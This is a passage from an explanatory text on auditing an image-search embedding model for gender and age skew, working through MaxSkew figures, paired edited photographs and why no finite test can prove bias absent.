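Half the people of each gender are young and half are older. The 100 corrected results for "smart person" consist of 38 older men, 14 young men, 11 older women and 37 young women. These results are almost balanced by gender and by age, but MaxSkew for the four combined groups is ln(0.38/0.25) = 0.42, well above the 0.18 expected by chance.

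Finally, the auditor edits each of 200 other photographs to make a female and a male version. The male version scores higher for "smart person" in 104 pairs, which is consistent with chance. It scores higher for "leader" in 148 pairs, well above the 86 to 114 that chance would usually produce. The skew for "leader" therefore comes at least partly from the person's appearance rather than the background.

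The auditor can report that the correction removed measurable gender skew from the top 100 results for three familiar captions on this collection, without a measurable loss in matching. The site cannot call its search free of gender bias, because all three new captions failed. The probe result is a good reason not to train a click predictor on these embeddings without further tests, although it doesn't prove that any search is biased. If the developers use "leader", "genius" and "homemaker" to improve the correction, the next audit will need different captions.

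### Why no finite test proves that bias is absent

Suppose the corrected model gives no skewed results in a test of 300 searches chosen at random from the site's log. If 1% of all searches in the log would still give skewed results, the chance of the test missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A site with a million searches a day could therefore still return skewed results for 10,000 of them. This estimate assumes that future searches will resemble those in the log.

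An auditor can check average scores for all captions at once by measuring the length of *δ*, the difference between the average image embeddings of women and men. If a caption's embedding has length 1, its average dot product with the image embeddings of women can't differ from its average with those of men by more than the length of *δ*.

For other photographs, the check is much less precise. With 5,000 photographs per group, *δ* can have a length of about 0.02 by chance, even if the groups have the same average in the wider population. That is five times the 0.004 gap that can determine which of two photographs ranks higher.

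Two groups can also match on every summary statistic an auditor compares, such as the mean or the mean square, and still differ in their full distributions. Passing an audit can therefore show only that a bias is unlikely to be larger or more common than some limit under the tested conditions. The auditor has to repeat the tests when the model, the photographs or the searches change.
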